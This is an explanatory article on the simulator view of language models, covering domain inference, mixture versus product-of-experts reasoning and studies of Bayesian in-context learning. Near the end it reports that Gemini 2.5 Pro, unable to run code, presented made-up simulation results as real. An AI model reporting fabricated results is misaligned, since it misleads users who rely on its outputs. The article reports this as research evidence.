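# The simulator view of language models: domain inference and reasoning across domains

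## The account, its origins and what it predicts

The simulator view holds that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, predict text by imitating the sources that could have produced it. A source may be an author, a genre, a website, a field of knowledge or some combination of these. People who apply the view to expertise often add that a model should do worse when a good answer has to draw on several fields, or domains, because the documents it learns to imitate mostly stay within one, such as contract law or number theory.

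### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and returns a probability for every token that might come next. In symbols, it computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the text so far, called the context. To produce a whole page, a program repeatedly draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again.

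Domain inference is a language model's implicit estimate, from the context, of which domain a text belongs to. The best guess at the next word depends on the domain. For example, after the sentence "The patient died four hours after the second dose," a medical paper might report the autopsy, a court filing might allege that the hospital had ignored a warning, and a novel might have a character telephone the widow. The sentence doesn't show which kind of document it comes from, so a good predictor has to assign some probability to each and update as evidence comes in. Once the words "Plaintiff further alleges" appear, the court filing is almost certain, and statutes and a demand for damages become likely later on.

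Developers build such a predictor by pre-training. They adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts a vast collection of text as well as it can. The result is a base model. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a problem solver. Developers feed it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the weights so that the responses they prefer become more likely. Part of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

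A model trained to be an assistant can still act as a predictor of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6, a post-trained model from Anthropic, received the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that normally marks a user's message. The model closed a quotation mark and continued with the technical settings of a Jupyter notebook, a type of file in which programmers mix code and notes. Apparently it had treated the words as text stored in such a file rather than as a request.

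### Characters came first

The name comes from "Simulators", an essay that the pseudonymous writer Janus posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2022. Janus compared base models such as GPT-3 to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a student sitting an exam, but the student's mark is not a measure of the laws. In the same way, Janus argued, the model is only the rule by which text unfolds, and people talk to a "simulacrum" that the rule produces. A simulacrum can be anything that text describes, not only a person, which makes this the broadest version of the account, though it contains no theory of expertise by field. Janus also argued that a predictor can be better than the writers it learned from, because it learns regularities that run across the whole collection of text. This argument gives some reason to doubt that synthesis across domains must suffer.

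Three months later, *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) took a similar position. It argued that a model, while predicting the next word, sometimes infers a partial picture of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the context, and that this picture then guides what the model writes. If a text begins by asserting that rutabagas are sentient, the model needs some idea of what else a person with that belief would say to predict the rest, even if such people are rare in the training data.

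The simulator view treats expertise as a property of the character. In one of Andreas's examples, GPT-3 continued a story about a physicist named Pat, who correctly predicted that a bowling ball and a leaf would fall at the same rate in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat get it wrong and then added a correction in the narrator's voice, so the correct physics still appeared in the text.

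In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) applied Janus's vocabulary to chatbots. They compared a chatbot to an improvising performer who has not settled on a part, and illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Each answer had narrowed a set of candidates, but the chatbot had never settled on one. They added that having the system write down its choice in a hidden note would prevent this. They proposed that the character a chatbot plays is likewise a set of candidates that narrows as the conversation proceeds.

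The only substantive claim about expertise is that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all its characters. This is weaker than it sounds, because a model that can play both a pharmacologist and a barrister may still lack any character who uses the two capacities together.

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model is the most developed version of the simulator view, though they say the idea is not original to them. On this account, a model learns in pre-training to simulate many personas, drawn from the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its data. Post-training then refines one of these, the Assistant, and users mainly deal with that character. Much of their evidence concerns personality, including fine-tuning experiments in which narrow training shifts the whole character. They come closest to discussing domains when they remark in passing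 that a pre-trained model may hold a "distribution over hypotheses" about the setting a text came from, such as what sort of author wrote it.

Andreas, Shanahan and colleagues, and Marks and colleagues describe agents, characters and personas, while Janus includes anything that text can depict. None of them claims that a model infers a field of expertise and then keeps to it. Applying the view to domains is a natural extension, since a field shapes its texts much as an author does, but results about characters do not necessarily apply to domains.

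### Three claims that can fail separately

Suppose the widow's lawyer asks a model whether the hospital is liable. A good answer needs pharmacology to work out how high the second dose would have pushed the drug's concentration in the blood, and the law of negligence to establish what a careful hospital would have done about it. This is cross-domain synthesis, an answer that needs knowledge or methods from two or more domains. Applied to such a case, the simulator view yields three claims, about what the model infers, what it leaves out, and how good its answer is.

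The inference claim is that the model estimates the domain from the context and that this estimate shapes its predictions. One can test this by putting the sentence about the patient under a journal's header and then under a court's, because real journals and filings continue such sentences very differently. The claim would be in doubt if the model's predictions barely changed, or if they changed only in response to the nearest few words, with no estimate that persisted from one sentence to the next.

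The confinement claim, which is stronger, is that a model's answer stays within the inferred domain even when the model has other knowledge that would help. A thought experiment by Marks and colleagues shows how a model can have knowledge that is absent from its answer. They imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows them only up to 2020. Training teaches the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could comply by switching to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob is not lying, since he has never heard of those games. Similarly, under the confinement claim, a model answering in a legal voice may lack the pharmacology to answer a question that it would answer well in a medical voice.

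Prompts that suggest a character have had a similar effect. Andreas recounts a 2022 experiment by Lin, Hilton and Evans on questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, roughly 38 percent of the answers were truthful. With a prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully, 58 percent were, and after a prompt full of conspiracy theories, fewer than 20 percent were. None of the prompts contained information about the questions, so the extra correct answers must have come from knowledge the model already had. The experiment used models of the GPT-3 generation, and its result concerns truthfulness, not fields of study. Telling later models to play an expert has had inconsistent and often negligible effects.

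Researchers could test confinement by first checking that the model can answer the pharmacology question when asked it separately, then asking for the legal analysis in a lawyer's language, without mentioning drug levels. If the model mentions the drug's build-up about as often as it does when the prompt reads like a clinical case, confinement is false for that pair of domains.

According to the synthesis claim, confinement makes a model's answers to cross-domain questions worse than one would expect from its knowledge of each domain. It would count against the claim if there were no shortfall once knowledge and difficulty were equal. It would also count against the claim if the shortfall stayed the same size after an experimenter removed the domain cues from the prompt, because the weakness would then be real but not caused by domain inference.

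The inference claim can be true while the other two are false, as a toy experiment by Andreas shows. He imagined an encyclopedia in which a third of the authors believe a set of statements A, a third believe a different set B, and a third believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article has a single author. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles of ten statements each, without labels showing who wrote them. A linear classifier could identify the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article, so the network had inferred its source. It still mixed statements from A and B in 36 percent of the articles it generated, because about a third of the authors it learned from mixed them too.

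Real libraries include this third type of author. Expert reports in malpractice cases combine pharmacology with negligence law, so a model that recognises such a report should use both. The number of such documents for a given pair of domains is an empirical matter, and it is presumably tiny for contract law and number theory.

There are other ways for some of the claims to be true and others false. The inferred domain might determine a model's vocabulary and layout while its facts come from a store shared across domains, so that it could write like a lawyer and still use pharmacological facts. Or a model might be confined to one domain at each moment without this harming the answer as a whole. A model that writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) can work through the drug levels in a clinical voice, then consider negligence in a legal one, using the clinical result it has already written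 down.

### Other reasons why synthesis might be poor

A poor answer to the lawyer's question would not by itself confirm the simulator view. The simplest alternative explanation is that the model never learned how the drug accumulates, in which case it would also fail the pharmacology question asked on its own.

Questions that span domains may also just be harder, because they tend to need more steps and errors compound. A model that gets the pharmacology right 90 percent of the time and the law right 90 percent of the time should get both right about 81 percent of the time if the errors are independent. A drop from 90 to 81 percent on the joint question therefore needs no special explanation, but a lower score does.

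A subtler possibility is that a model has trouble chaining the facts it stores. A two-hop question requires two facts, such as who wrote a book and where that person was born. A model may have stored both facts and still fail to name the birthplace of the book's author, because to answer directly it must retrieve the first fact and use it to find the second within a fixed number of internal steps. In 2022, Andreas pointed to the general limit that a network of this type does a fixed amount of computation for each token, while planning algorithms can search for as long as they need. Writing out intermediate results helps but takes up room in the context. This is much less of a constraint now, as Andreas was writing about contexts of a few thousand tokens and current models accept far more. Trouble with chaining should appear within a single domain as well as across two, which distinguishes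 it from confinement.

A model may also fail to join distant fields because it gets too few attempts. In early 2025 Demski, an AI alignment researcher, asked on a forum whether language models had produced any original insight. One reply likened mathematical discovery to brute-force search, in which someone thinks up five half-baked generalisations, throws out four, finds that the fifth fails as well, and notices a useful trick along the way. AI systems have since proved open conjectures, so the doubt behind the question is out of date, but the comparison to search still applies. If too little search is the cause, more attempts and better filtering should raise cross-domain scores without any change to the domain cues in the prompt.

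Training that rewards conventional answers could produce the same symptom. If the people or programs that score a model's responses give higher scores to the textbook reply, the model learns to leave out unusual connections it could have made. Shanahan and colleagues noted in 2023 that the reinforcement learning which makes chatbots safer can also dampen their creativity. If this training is the cause, the base model should make unusual connections more often than the assistant built from it. Confinement by domain comes from the make-up of the training documents, so it should already be present in the base model.

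### Whether the view can be wrong

Developers train a base model to match the distribution of human text. A perfect predictor would have to behave as though it had inferred which source produced the text, so the claim that a model imitates sources is close to the claim that its training succeeded. A more serious problem is that the view can explain any output. A brilliant answer can be explained as imitation of a brilliant person, a correct one as imitation of an expert, and a mistaken one as imitation of a layman.

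Marks and colleagues face this difficulty in their own version. They accept that behaviour unlike that of any human or fictional character would be evidence against it, but concede that such cases are often hard to judge. There are many possible cases. For example, models have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its chain of thought, told the user it was incorrect, then apologised and changed its answer. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the model portraying its character badly, much as a novelist who does not know the boiling point of water will give a wrong figure to a character who ought to know it. This may well be right, but it means that many apparent counterexamples cannot count against the account unless someone can establish independently what the model is able to do.

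The charge that the view is empty goes too far in one respect, because predicting a text can require abilities that its author didn't need to write it. A hash function turns any input into a short code. Computing the code is easy, but recovering the input from it is practically impossible. Suppose a web page prints the code first and the input underneath. The page's author started from the input, but a model predicting the page from top to bottom would have to recover the input from the code, and imitating the author perfectly would not help. Training on prediction can therefore reward abilities that no source of the training text had. How much of a real model's skill is of this kind is an empirical question, so the view includes a claim that could be false.

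The account predicts much more when the sources are specified in advance. If sets A and B in Andreas's encyclopedia share no statements, a network that had learned only how common each statement is would pick from A or B at even odds every time. It would write a ten-statement article drawn entirely from A about once in a thousand attempts (1 in 2¹⁰). A network that infers a single author for each article should do so about a third of the time. Andreas found that 31 percent of the generated articles drew entirely from A and 33 percent entirely from B. Andreas also set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, and 89 percent of what it then generated was A-type.

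Nobody has a list of the sources behind a real training collection, but the account still supports a similar prediction. If confinement comes from how documents divide knowledge, it should be severe for domains that rarely appear in the same document and mild for domains that often do, provided the questions are equally hard and the model knows the relevant facts. A model should do badly on questions that combine contract law with number theory, and fairly well on questions that combine pharmacology with malpractice law. A shortfall of the same size for both pairs would point towards one of the rival explanations.

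### What post-training changes

The argument that a predictor must infer its source applies to a model trained only to predict, but the models people now use have since been trained for other goals as well. Shanahan and colleagues therefore discussed only base models. They called the effect of reinforcement learning on their metaphor "unclear" and warned that the distinction between the simulator and its characters might start to break down.

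Marks and colleagues consider the reply that fine-tuning only gives the predictor more evidence. On this view, each training example changes the odds of different hypotheses about the author, and the finished assistant is still a predictor working from the revised odds. They judge this too strong, partly because of an experiment of their own. They wrote messages in which a user offers the model one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. They cut each message off just before the result and had the model continue the user's words. Because the text clearly specified a coin flip, a faithful predictor should give heads and tails about even odds. In one case, where heads meant a dice problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The tilt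 towards the preferred task held across 50 variants, while the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically stayed near even.

Reinforcement learning could weaken the view further because it changes what training rewards. Pre-training rewards a continuation for resembling what the source wrote, but in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a program may check only the final answer. If borrowing a method from a distant field yields the right answer, training strengthens the borrowing, even if no document does the same. Marks and colleagues point out that networks starting from random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning, with no human games to imitate.

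Researchers have not settled how much language models learn in post-training and how much post-training only brings out what they learned in pre-training. Marks and colleagues cite one 2025 study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn from scratch how to solve hard chess puzzles. They have the impression that the persona account did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they expect that much more post-training could make it one.

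Even if the simulator view is entirely correct, post-training might loosen the confinement that limits cross-domain synthesis. The source that a chatbot imitates may be the Assistant, a character who answers questions about pharmacology in one conversation and negligence in the next and is not confined to any field. Developers now train new base models on text that includes accounts of earlier chatbots, so this kind of source exists before post-training begins. When a current assistant handles the lawyer's question well, it may have stopped imitating sources, or it may be imitating one that knows many fields. Putting the same question to its base model, once as a passage from a court filing and once as a chatbot transcript, would help to tell which.

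## Theory: inferring a source, and why averaging is not combining

When the source of a text cannot be determined, probability theory requires a predictor to take a weighted average of how the possible sources would continue it. The synthesis claim is appealing largely because averaging two experts is a poor way to combine what they know. Whether the claim holds also depends on what the training documents contain and how a network stores what it learned from them.

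### The mixture formula

Suppose that every document has exactly one source. Given a context, the probability that a particular source wrote it and that a particular token comes next is P(source | context) × P(next | source, context). Adding this up over all the sources gives the probability of the token:

P(next | context) = Σ P(source | context) × P(next | source, context)

The result is a mixture in which each source is weighted by its posterior, the probability of that source given the context. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to P(source) × P(context | source). The prior, P(source), is the share of all documents that come from that source. P(context | source) is the probability that the source would have written this context.

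Suppose a model reads "The patient died four hours after the second dose" and its posterior is 0.7 for a medical journal and 0.3 for a court filing. Suppose also that the next word is "negligently" once in 10,000 times in the journal and once in 100 times in the filing. The mixture gives the word a probability of 0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.00307, or about once in 326. Nearly all of that probability comes from the court filing, although it is the less likely source.

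Pre-training pushes a network towards this formula. For each token, the training program computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. The average penalty is the sum of the text's entropy, or inherent unpredictability, which no predictor can reduce, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and the network's, which is zero only when the two are identical. The best possible network therefore reproduces the true distribution, which is the mixture if documents come from hidden sources. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) sets out this argument for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The argument holds exactly only with unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect optimisation, so a real network can at best come close to the true distribution.

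The argument applies only to the network's outputs. A network could produce the right probabilities without calculating a posterior internally, and matching predictions may not even determine which posterior would explain them. Aswadi and colleagues give an example in which two different priors lead to posteriors with the same average, and so to the same average predictions, even though one posterior has a single peak and the other has several.

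Their remedy is to sample continuations from the network. They trained a small transformer on sequences of coin flips, each from a coin with its own unknown bias. They gave it 32 flips, 5 of which were ones, had it continue the sequence many times, and computed the share of ones in each finished sequence. The spread of these shares closely tracked the exact posterior for the coin's bias. The same method should work in principle for domains. If someone sampled a thousand continuations of the sentence about the patient, the fraction that turned into court filings would estimate the model's posterior probability for that source.

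### How quickly one domain wins

A posterior can start out evenly split between domains and still settle quickly on one. The log odds of medicine over law are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their posterior probabilities, measured in nats. They start at the logarithm of the prior odds, and each new token adds the logarithm of how much likelier that token is in a medical text than in a legal one, given the words before it. A token that adds 0.5 nats is about 1.65 times as likely in a medical text as in a legal one, which is modest evidence.

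Suppose medicine and law start out equally likely, and each token gives 0.5 nats of evidence for one or the other. If 10 tokens all point to medicine, the evidence adds up to 5 nats, and the odds for medicine are e⁵, or about 148 to 1. After 20 such tokens, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. But if 12 tokens point to medicine and 8 to law, the net evidence is only 2 nats, and the odds are about 7 to 1.

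Clues rarely all point to the same domain. If every token favours one of two domains by 0.5 nats, and the two domains mirror each other, a token favours the correct domain about 62 percent of the time. In an ordinary medical passage, then, about twelve out of twenty tokens favour medicine. The posterior still settles within a paragraph or two. In a text of 200 tokens with the same proportions, 120 against 80, the odds for medicine are about 485 million to 1. Real evidence builds up more slowly because words repeat, and the second "plaintiff" in a paragraph adds little to the first.

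This arithmetic is the best theoretical argument for the confinement claim. A predictor that mixes only a medical source and a legal source will give almost all its weight to the medical one even when 40 percent of a text's tokens are more probable under the legal one. From then on, its predictions are practically the same as the medical source's.

### What Xie and colleagues proved

The best-known theorem about this kind of inference concerns in-context learning, in which a model does a new task from examples in the prompt, without changing its weights. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability as the next word, although nobody had trained it to learn from lists of examples. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that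 the model infers what kind of document could contain all the examples and then continues that document.

In the mathematical version, hidden Markov models generate the documents. A hidden Markov model moves through a chain of unobserved states, each depending only on the one before, and emits a token at every step. A latent concept, written θ, sets the probabilities of moving between states. The concept behind short biographies, for instance, makes a nationality likely to follow a name and an occupation likely to follow a nationality. To generate a document, one draws a concept from a prior and then runs the chain. The concept corresponds to the source in the mixture formula.

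A prompt consists of n examples that share one concept, θ*. Each example is k tokens long and ends with its answer, and a delimiter such as a line break separates it from the next. Such prompts hardly ever occur in the training documents, since a biography, for example, does not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The hard part of the proof is showing that the model can infer the concept despite these odd transitions.

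Xie and colleagues assumed that the model has fitted its training distribution perfectly and that θ* is one of the concepts in that distribution. They also assumed that the delimiter does not favour any concept much, that examples begin in roughly the way text begins after a delimiter, and that θ* makes no transition impossible. The last requirement, which they call distinguishability, is that for every rival concept θ

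Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε(start) + ε(delimiter)

where j runs over the k tokens of an example. The left side is the evidence that one example provides against the rival. The right side bounds the misleading evidence that comes from the unnatural joins.

Under these assumptions, as the number of examples n grows without limit, the model's top answer becomes the most likely answer under θ*, and no other predictor has a lower error rate. In the proof, each rival's weight relative to θ* is exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. Distinguishability makes r negative in the limit, so the weight approaches zero. The 148 to 1 odds come from the same calculation, with tokens in place of whole examples. Two further theorems cover rivals that the examples cannot rule out, which make nearly the same predictions as θ*. The extra error in this case falls roughly in proportion to 1/k,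 where k is the length of each example.

To test the idea on trained networks, the team generated a synthetic dataset called GINC, with 1,000 documents totaling about 10 million tokens, drawn from an equal mixture of five concepts. Small transformers trained on it answered more accurately when given more examples and longer ones. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of length 10, a 4-layer transformer got 60 percent right and a 16-layer one got 85 percent. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time, got 96 percent. Extra examples did not help networks trained on a single concept. Training on random transitions also failed, even though it exposed the networks to every possible pair of tokens, because they needed documents with a hidden concept to infer.

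For cross-domain synthesis, the most important assumption is that θ* belongs to the training concepts. The theorem describes how a model selects a concept it already has, and does not cover a prompt that needs two of them. When the team prompted a 4-layer transformer with examples from five new, randomly chosen concepts, in-context learning failed. Those concepts were not blends of the old ones, so the test shows only that this network could not handle concepts outside its training family. The assumptions also do not describe ordinary language and, as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, the result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

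### Averaging and multiplying

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the widow's lawyer asks why the hospital is liable, and there are only three possible answers. An answer about the drug is most likely in medical texts, and one about duty is most likely in legal texts. An answer that joins the two has a middling probability in both.

| Answer | Medical source | Legal source | Equal mixture | Normalised product |
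|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second dose was more than his kidneys could clear | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.4005 | 0.02 |
| The hospital breached its duty of care | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.4005 | 0.02 |
| The hospital gave the second dose although a blood test showed that his kidneys could not clear it | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.96 |

The mixture gives the joint answer a probability of 0.199 whatever the weights, because both sources give it 0.199. In general, no mixture can give an answer a probability above the highest that any of its sources gives it. The product multiplies the two sources' probabilities for each answer, which gives 0.199 × 0.199, or about 0.04, for the joint answer and 0.0008 for each of the others. Dividing by the total, so that the results add up to 1, gives the joint answer a probability of about 0.96.

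Geoffrey Hinton developed this way of combining models around 2000 under the name "products of experts". Any source in a product can nearly rule out an answer by giving it a very low probability, whereas a mixture can still give that answer a good chance if one other source gives it a high probability.

Longer answers don't make the mixture combine its sources. A predictor that follows the formula updates its posterior after every token it writes, so its early words commit it to one source. Its answers have the same distribution as if one source had been drawn at the start, with the posterior as the odds, and had written the whole answer. About half the answers to the lawyer would come from the medical source and half from the legal one. A reader of many answers might see both kinds of expertise, but no single answer would draw on both sources.

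A mixture is the right calculation for predicting the text of a document whose author is unknown, which is the task in pre-training. The lawyer instead wants to know what is true, and when two experts hold separate evidence, the right calculation for that is a product. The product is correct if all answers were equally likely beforehand and the two bodies of evidence are independent once the answer is fixed.

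Products also have a weakness, because they treat a source's ignorance as disagreement. Suppose legal texts hardly ever mention kidneys, so the legal source gives the joint answer a probability of 0.0001 and moves the difference to its own top answer. The normalised product then gives the joint answer only about 1 percent. Multiplying works only if each source gives reasonable probabilities to answers that lie partly outside its field.

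A transformer's design permits both operations. Its final step turns each token's score into a probability by exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total. If one part of the network adds scores that reflect pharmacology and another adds scores that reflect negligence law, the result is the product of the two distributions, rescaled to sum to one. Training may not produce such parts, since its objective rewards a product only where the real documents are distributed like one.

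### What the synthesis claim still needs

The mixture formula is an identity, so it holds for any way of dividing documents among sources. The sources need not match academic fields. For example, expert reports in malpractice cases can be a source of their own.

Such a source can have the highest posterior even if it is rare. To the example with tokens worth 0.5 nats each, we can add writers of expert reports, half of whose tokens lean towards medicine and half towards law. We assume they wrote one document in a thousand, with medicine and law sharing the rest equally. For a text of 200 evenly split tokens, medicine and law are tied, and a writer of expert reports is 486 times as likely as either to produce it. Because expert reports are rare, their posterior is only about one third. After 400 evenly split tokens, the odds in their favour are about 236 to 1. The model would then predict what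 an expert witness would write, and an expert witness might give the joint answer a probability of 0.9. The rule that no mixture can beat its best source still holds, but the best source now knows both fields.

This works only if the network has learned the source. The network may learn how experts reason from a thousand of their reports, but not from three. So the synthesis claim depends on the premise that too few documents combine the two domains for the network to learn from them.

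It also depends on the premise that the model learns each domain as a whole, including its facts, vocabulary and habits of argument. The model might instead represent field, style and task as separate factors. With 20 fields, 10 styles and 15 tasks, there are 3,000 possible combinations, and the training text may not contain them all. A network that learned the 45 separate components could still produce the missing combinations. Xie and colleagues suggested a similar way to overcome the failure on new concepts. If a concept splits into semantics and syntax, a model might handle combinations of the two that it had never seen.

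Separating field from style would not by itself let a model use pharmacology and negligence law at once. The model would also need to have several fields active at the same time. Each active field could then add its own scores, and the result would be closer to a product. If only one field can be active at a time, the model still has to choose between them. Measurements of internal activity offer evidence about which description is more accurate, and some small models trained on known mixtures do fail on blends.

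If both premises hold, the numbers in the table apply and the joint answer stays at 0.199. If either fails, a model can follow the mixture formula exactly and still be good at cross-domain synthesis.

### Do language models follow Bayes' rule?

All of this assumes that trained language models behave roughly as the formula requires. Researchers disagree about whether they do, partly because they have measured different things.

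The sharpest challenge came from Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Their test relies on the principle that a predictor should learn nothing from data it generated itself. For example, a model sees 50 flips of a biased coin and gives a probability of heads on flip 51. It then generates a run of further flips and gives a probability of heads on the flip after those. Averaged over many generated runs, the second probability should equal the first. Statisticians call this the martingale property. A Bayesian predictor must have it whenever the data are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information.

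Falck and colleagues ran the test on older models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the models generated 25 coin flips, most stayed within the range of a Bayesian reference, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more frequent with 100 flips. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. On made-up patient records, which stated in words whether a person had a symptom and a disease, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 departed from the reference. The researchers concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

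They also recognised that long sequences are a harsh test, because small lapses accumulate. A model with a 1 percent chance of straying at each step will stray at least once in 100 steps about 63 percent of the time. But the failures on the bell curve and the patient records came from runs of only 50 and 40 invented items, so accumulated lapses explain them less well.

A better defence starts from the point in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) that exchangeability is an assumption about the process that generates the data, not about the network. Much of the text on the internet breaks this assumption. For example, people who type out "random" zeros and ones switch between the two more often than a coin would. If a model gives some weight to such a source, its prediction for the next digit should depend on the last one, so it would fail the martingale test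 while following the mixture formula exactly. The test refutes only the narrower idea that models treat lists of examples as independent draws from one fixed source. This defence has a weakness, because anyone with complete freedom to choose the sources can fit almost any behaviour.

Measuring the distance from a particular Bayesian predictor avoids that problem. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models change their predictions when someone reorders the examples, which an exact Bayesian would not do with exchangeable data. (In GINC, too, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percent.) To calculate how much this order dependence worsens predictions, they gave two Qwen2.5 models 256 random symbols and scored the prediction of the next one, after blending in a 1 percent uniform guess. The models'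 loss exceeded the Bayesian predictor's by 0.011 to 0.020 bits per prediction with two possible symbols and by 0.022 to 0.039 bits with four. A fair coin flip carries one bit, so the difference is small. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to a simple rule that uses the frequencies seen so far, especially when there were few examples.

For everyday questions, the drift may be temporary. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting with five independently sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the drift. Levelling off is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient.

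Small departures of this kind matter little for the simulator view. The confinement argument needs a posterior that concentrates on one source, and if the odds are several million to one, the posterior will still concentrate even when the inference is fairly inexact. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that a Bayesian model can help explain a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, and that the system's departures from the model can be informative.

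### Which sources a network learns

The premise that models learn domains as wholes is more open to challenge from evidence about the prior, meaning which sources a network treats as possible. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, distinguish between recognising a skill learned in pre-training and learning a new one from the examples in the prompt. They class the theorem of Xie and colleagues as an account of recognition. If models could only recognise skills, confinement would be hard to escape.

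Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied when a network memorizes its training tasks and when it generalizes beyond them. They trained small transformers on a fixed number of tasks, D, and compared their behaviour with two Bayesian predictors. In one of the three settings, each task is an urn with its own proportions of coloured balls, and the network predicts the next ball drawn. The memorizing predictor applies the mixture formula to the D training urns. The generalizing predictor allows for any urn that the same process might have produced, and in effect it counts the colours seen so far. The other two settings, linear regression and classification, have the same two kinds of predictor.

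The researchers asked which predictor a rational learner with a network's limitations would prefer, an approach from cognitive science called rational analysis. They described the network as a weighted average of the two predictors, with log odds in favour of memorizing given by

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

Here N is the number of training steps and ΔL is how much better the memorizing predictor does on the training tasks. The last term measures how much more complex the memorizing predictor is, which the team estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. Only α, β and γ were fitted to the networks' behaviour. The formula then predicted the networks' outputs throughout training, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns, an R² of 0.97 for regression and 92 percent agreement for classification.

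When there are few tasks, a list of them is simple to store, and the network ends up memorizing it. When there are many, the list is so complex that the network keeps using the general rule for much longer. With an intermediate number of tasks, the network first learns the rule and later switches to the memorized list. Wider networks memorized more.

This may explain why the transformer trained on GINC could not handle new concepts. It had seen only five, and having so few favours learning a list. A real training collection has an enormous number of sources, which should favour learning what they have in common. That weakens the premise that models learn domains as fixed wholes, but only slightly, because each new task in these experiments was another member of a simple family, such as one more urn. Combining pharmacology and negligence law in a sound argument is a bigger step, and the urn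 experiments don't show whether a network can do it.

Wurgaft and colleagues also concluded from their result that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. Earlier researchers had called networks non-Bayesian when they generalized, because memorizing gives lower loss on the training tasks. But the same behaviour can be Bayes-optimal if the prior includes a preference for simplicity.

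### Working out the probabilities in writing

Pre-training does not give a model a general ability to apply Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines a task with five rounds. In each round, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user and then sees which one the user wanted. From this it has to infer the user's hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. The unmodified Gemma-2 9B agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about one time in three, which is roughly chance. A version fine-tuned on the user's true choices agreed 69 percent of the time, and a version fine-tuned on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations agreed 84 percent of the time. Those recommendations were sometimes wrong, but they were reasonable given the evidence, and training on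 them taught the model more about inference than training on the correct answers did.

Models that write out their reasoning do much better. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They gave models the prior, the full statistical rules and the results so far, and asked for a probability for each class. Without a chain of thought, all five models tested drifted far from the correct posterior. When the models also chose the experiments, their final probability for the true class was at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program's. With reasoning switched on, recent open models came close to the correct posterior, and Gemma-4-31B matched the program's performance.

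In a harder version, no simple formula gives the posterior. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this and the need for a simulation, but without a way to run code it reported made-up results. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

These experiments measured stated probabilities, so they are weak evidence about whether next-token prediction itself follows the mixture formula. They matter for synthesis because a model that can carry out Bayes' rule in writing can in principle also multiply a pharmacologist's probabilities by a lawyer's, instead of averaging them. But the protein worlds supplied every number the calculation required. To answer a lawyer's question, the model would first have to notice that pharmacology is relevant, then come up with the numbers itself.

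## Small models trained on known mixtures

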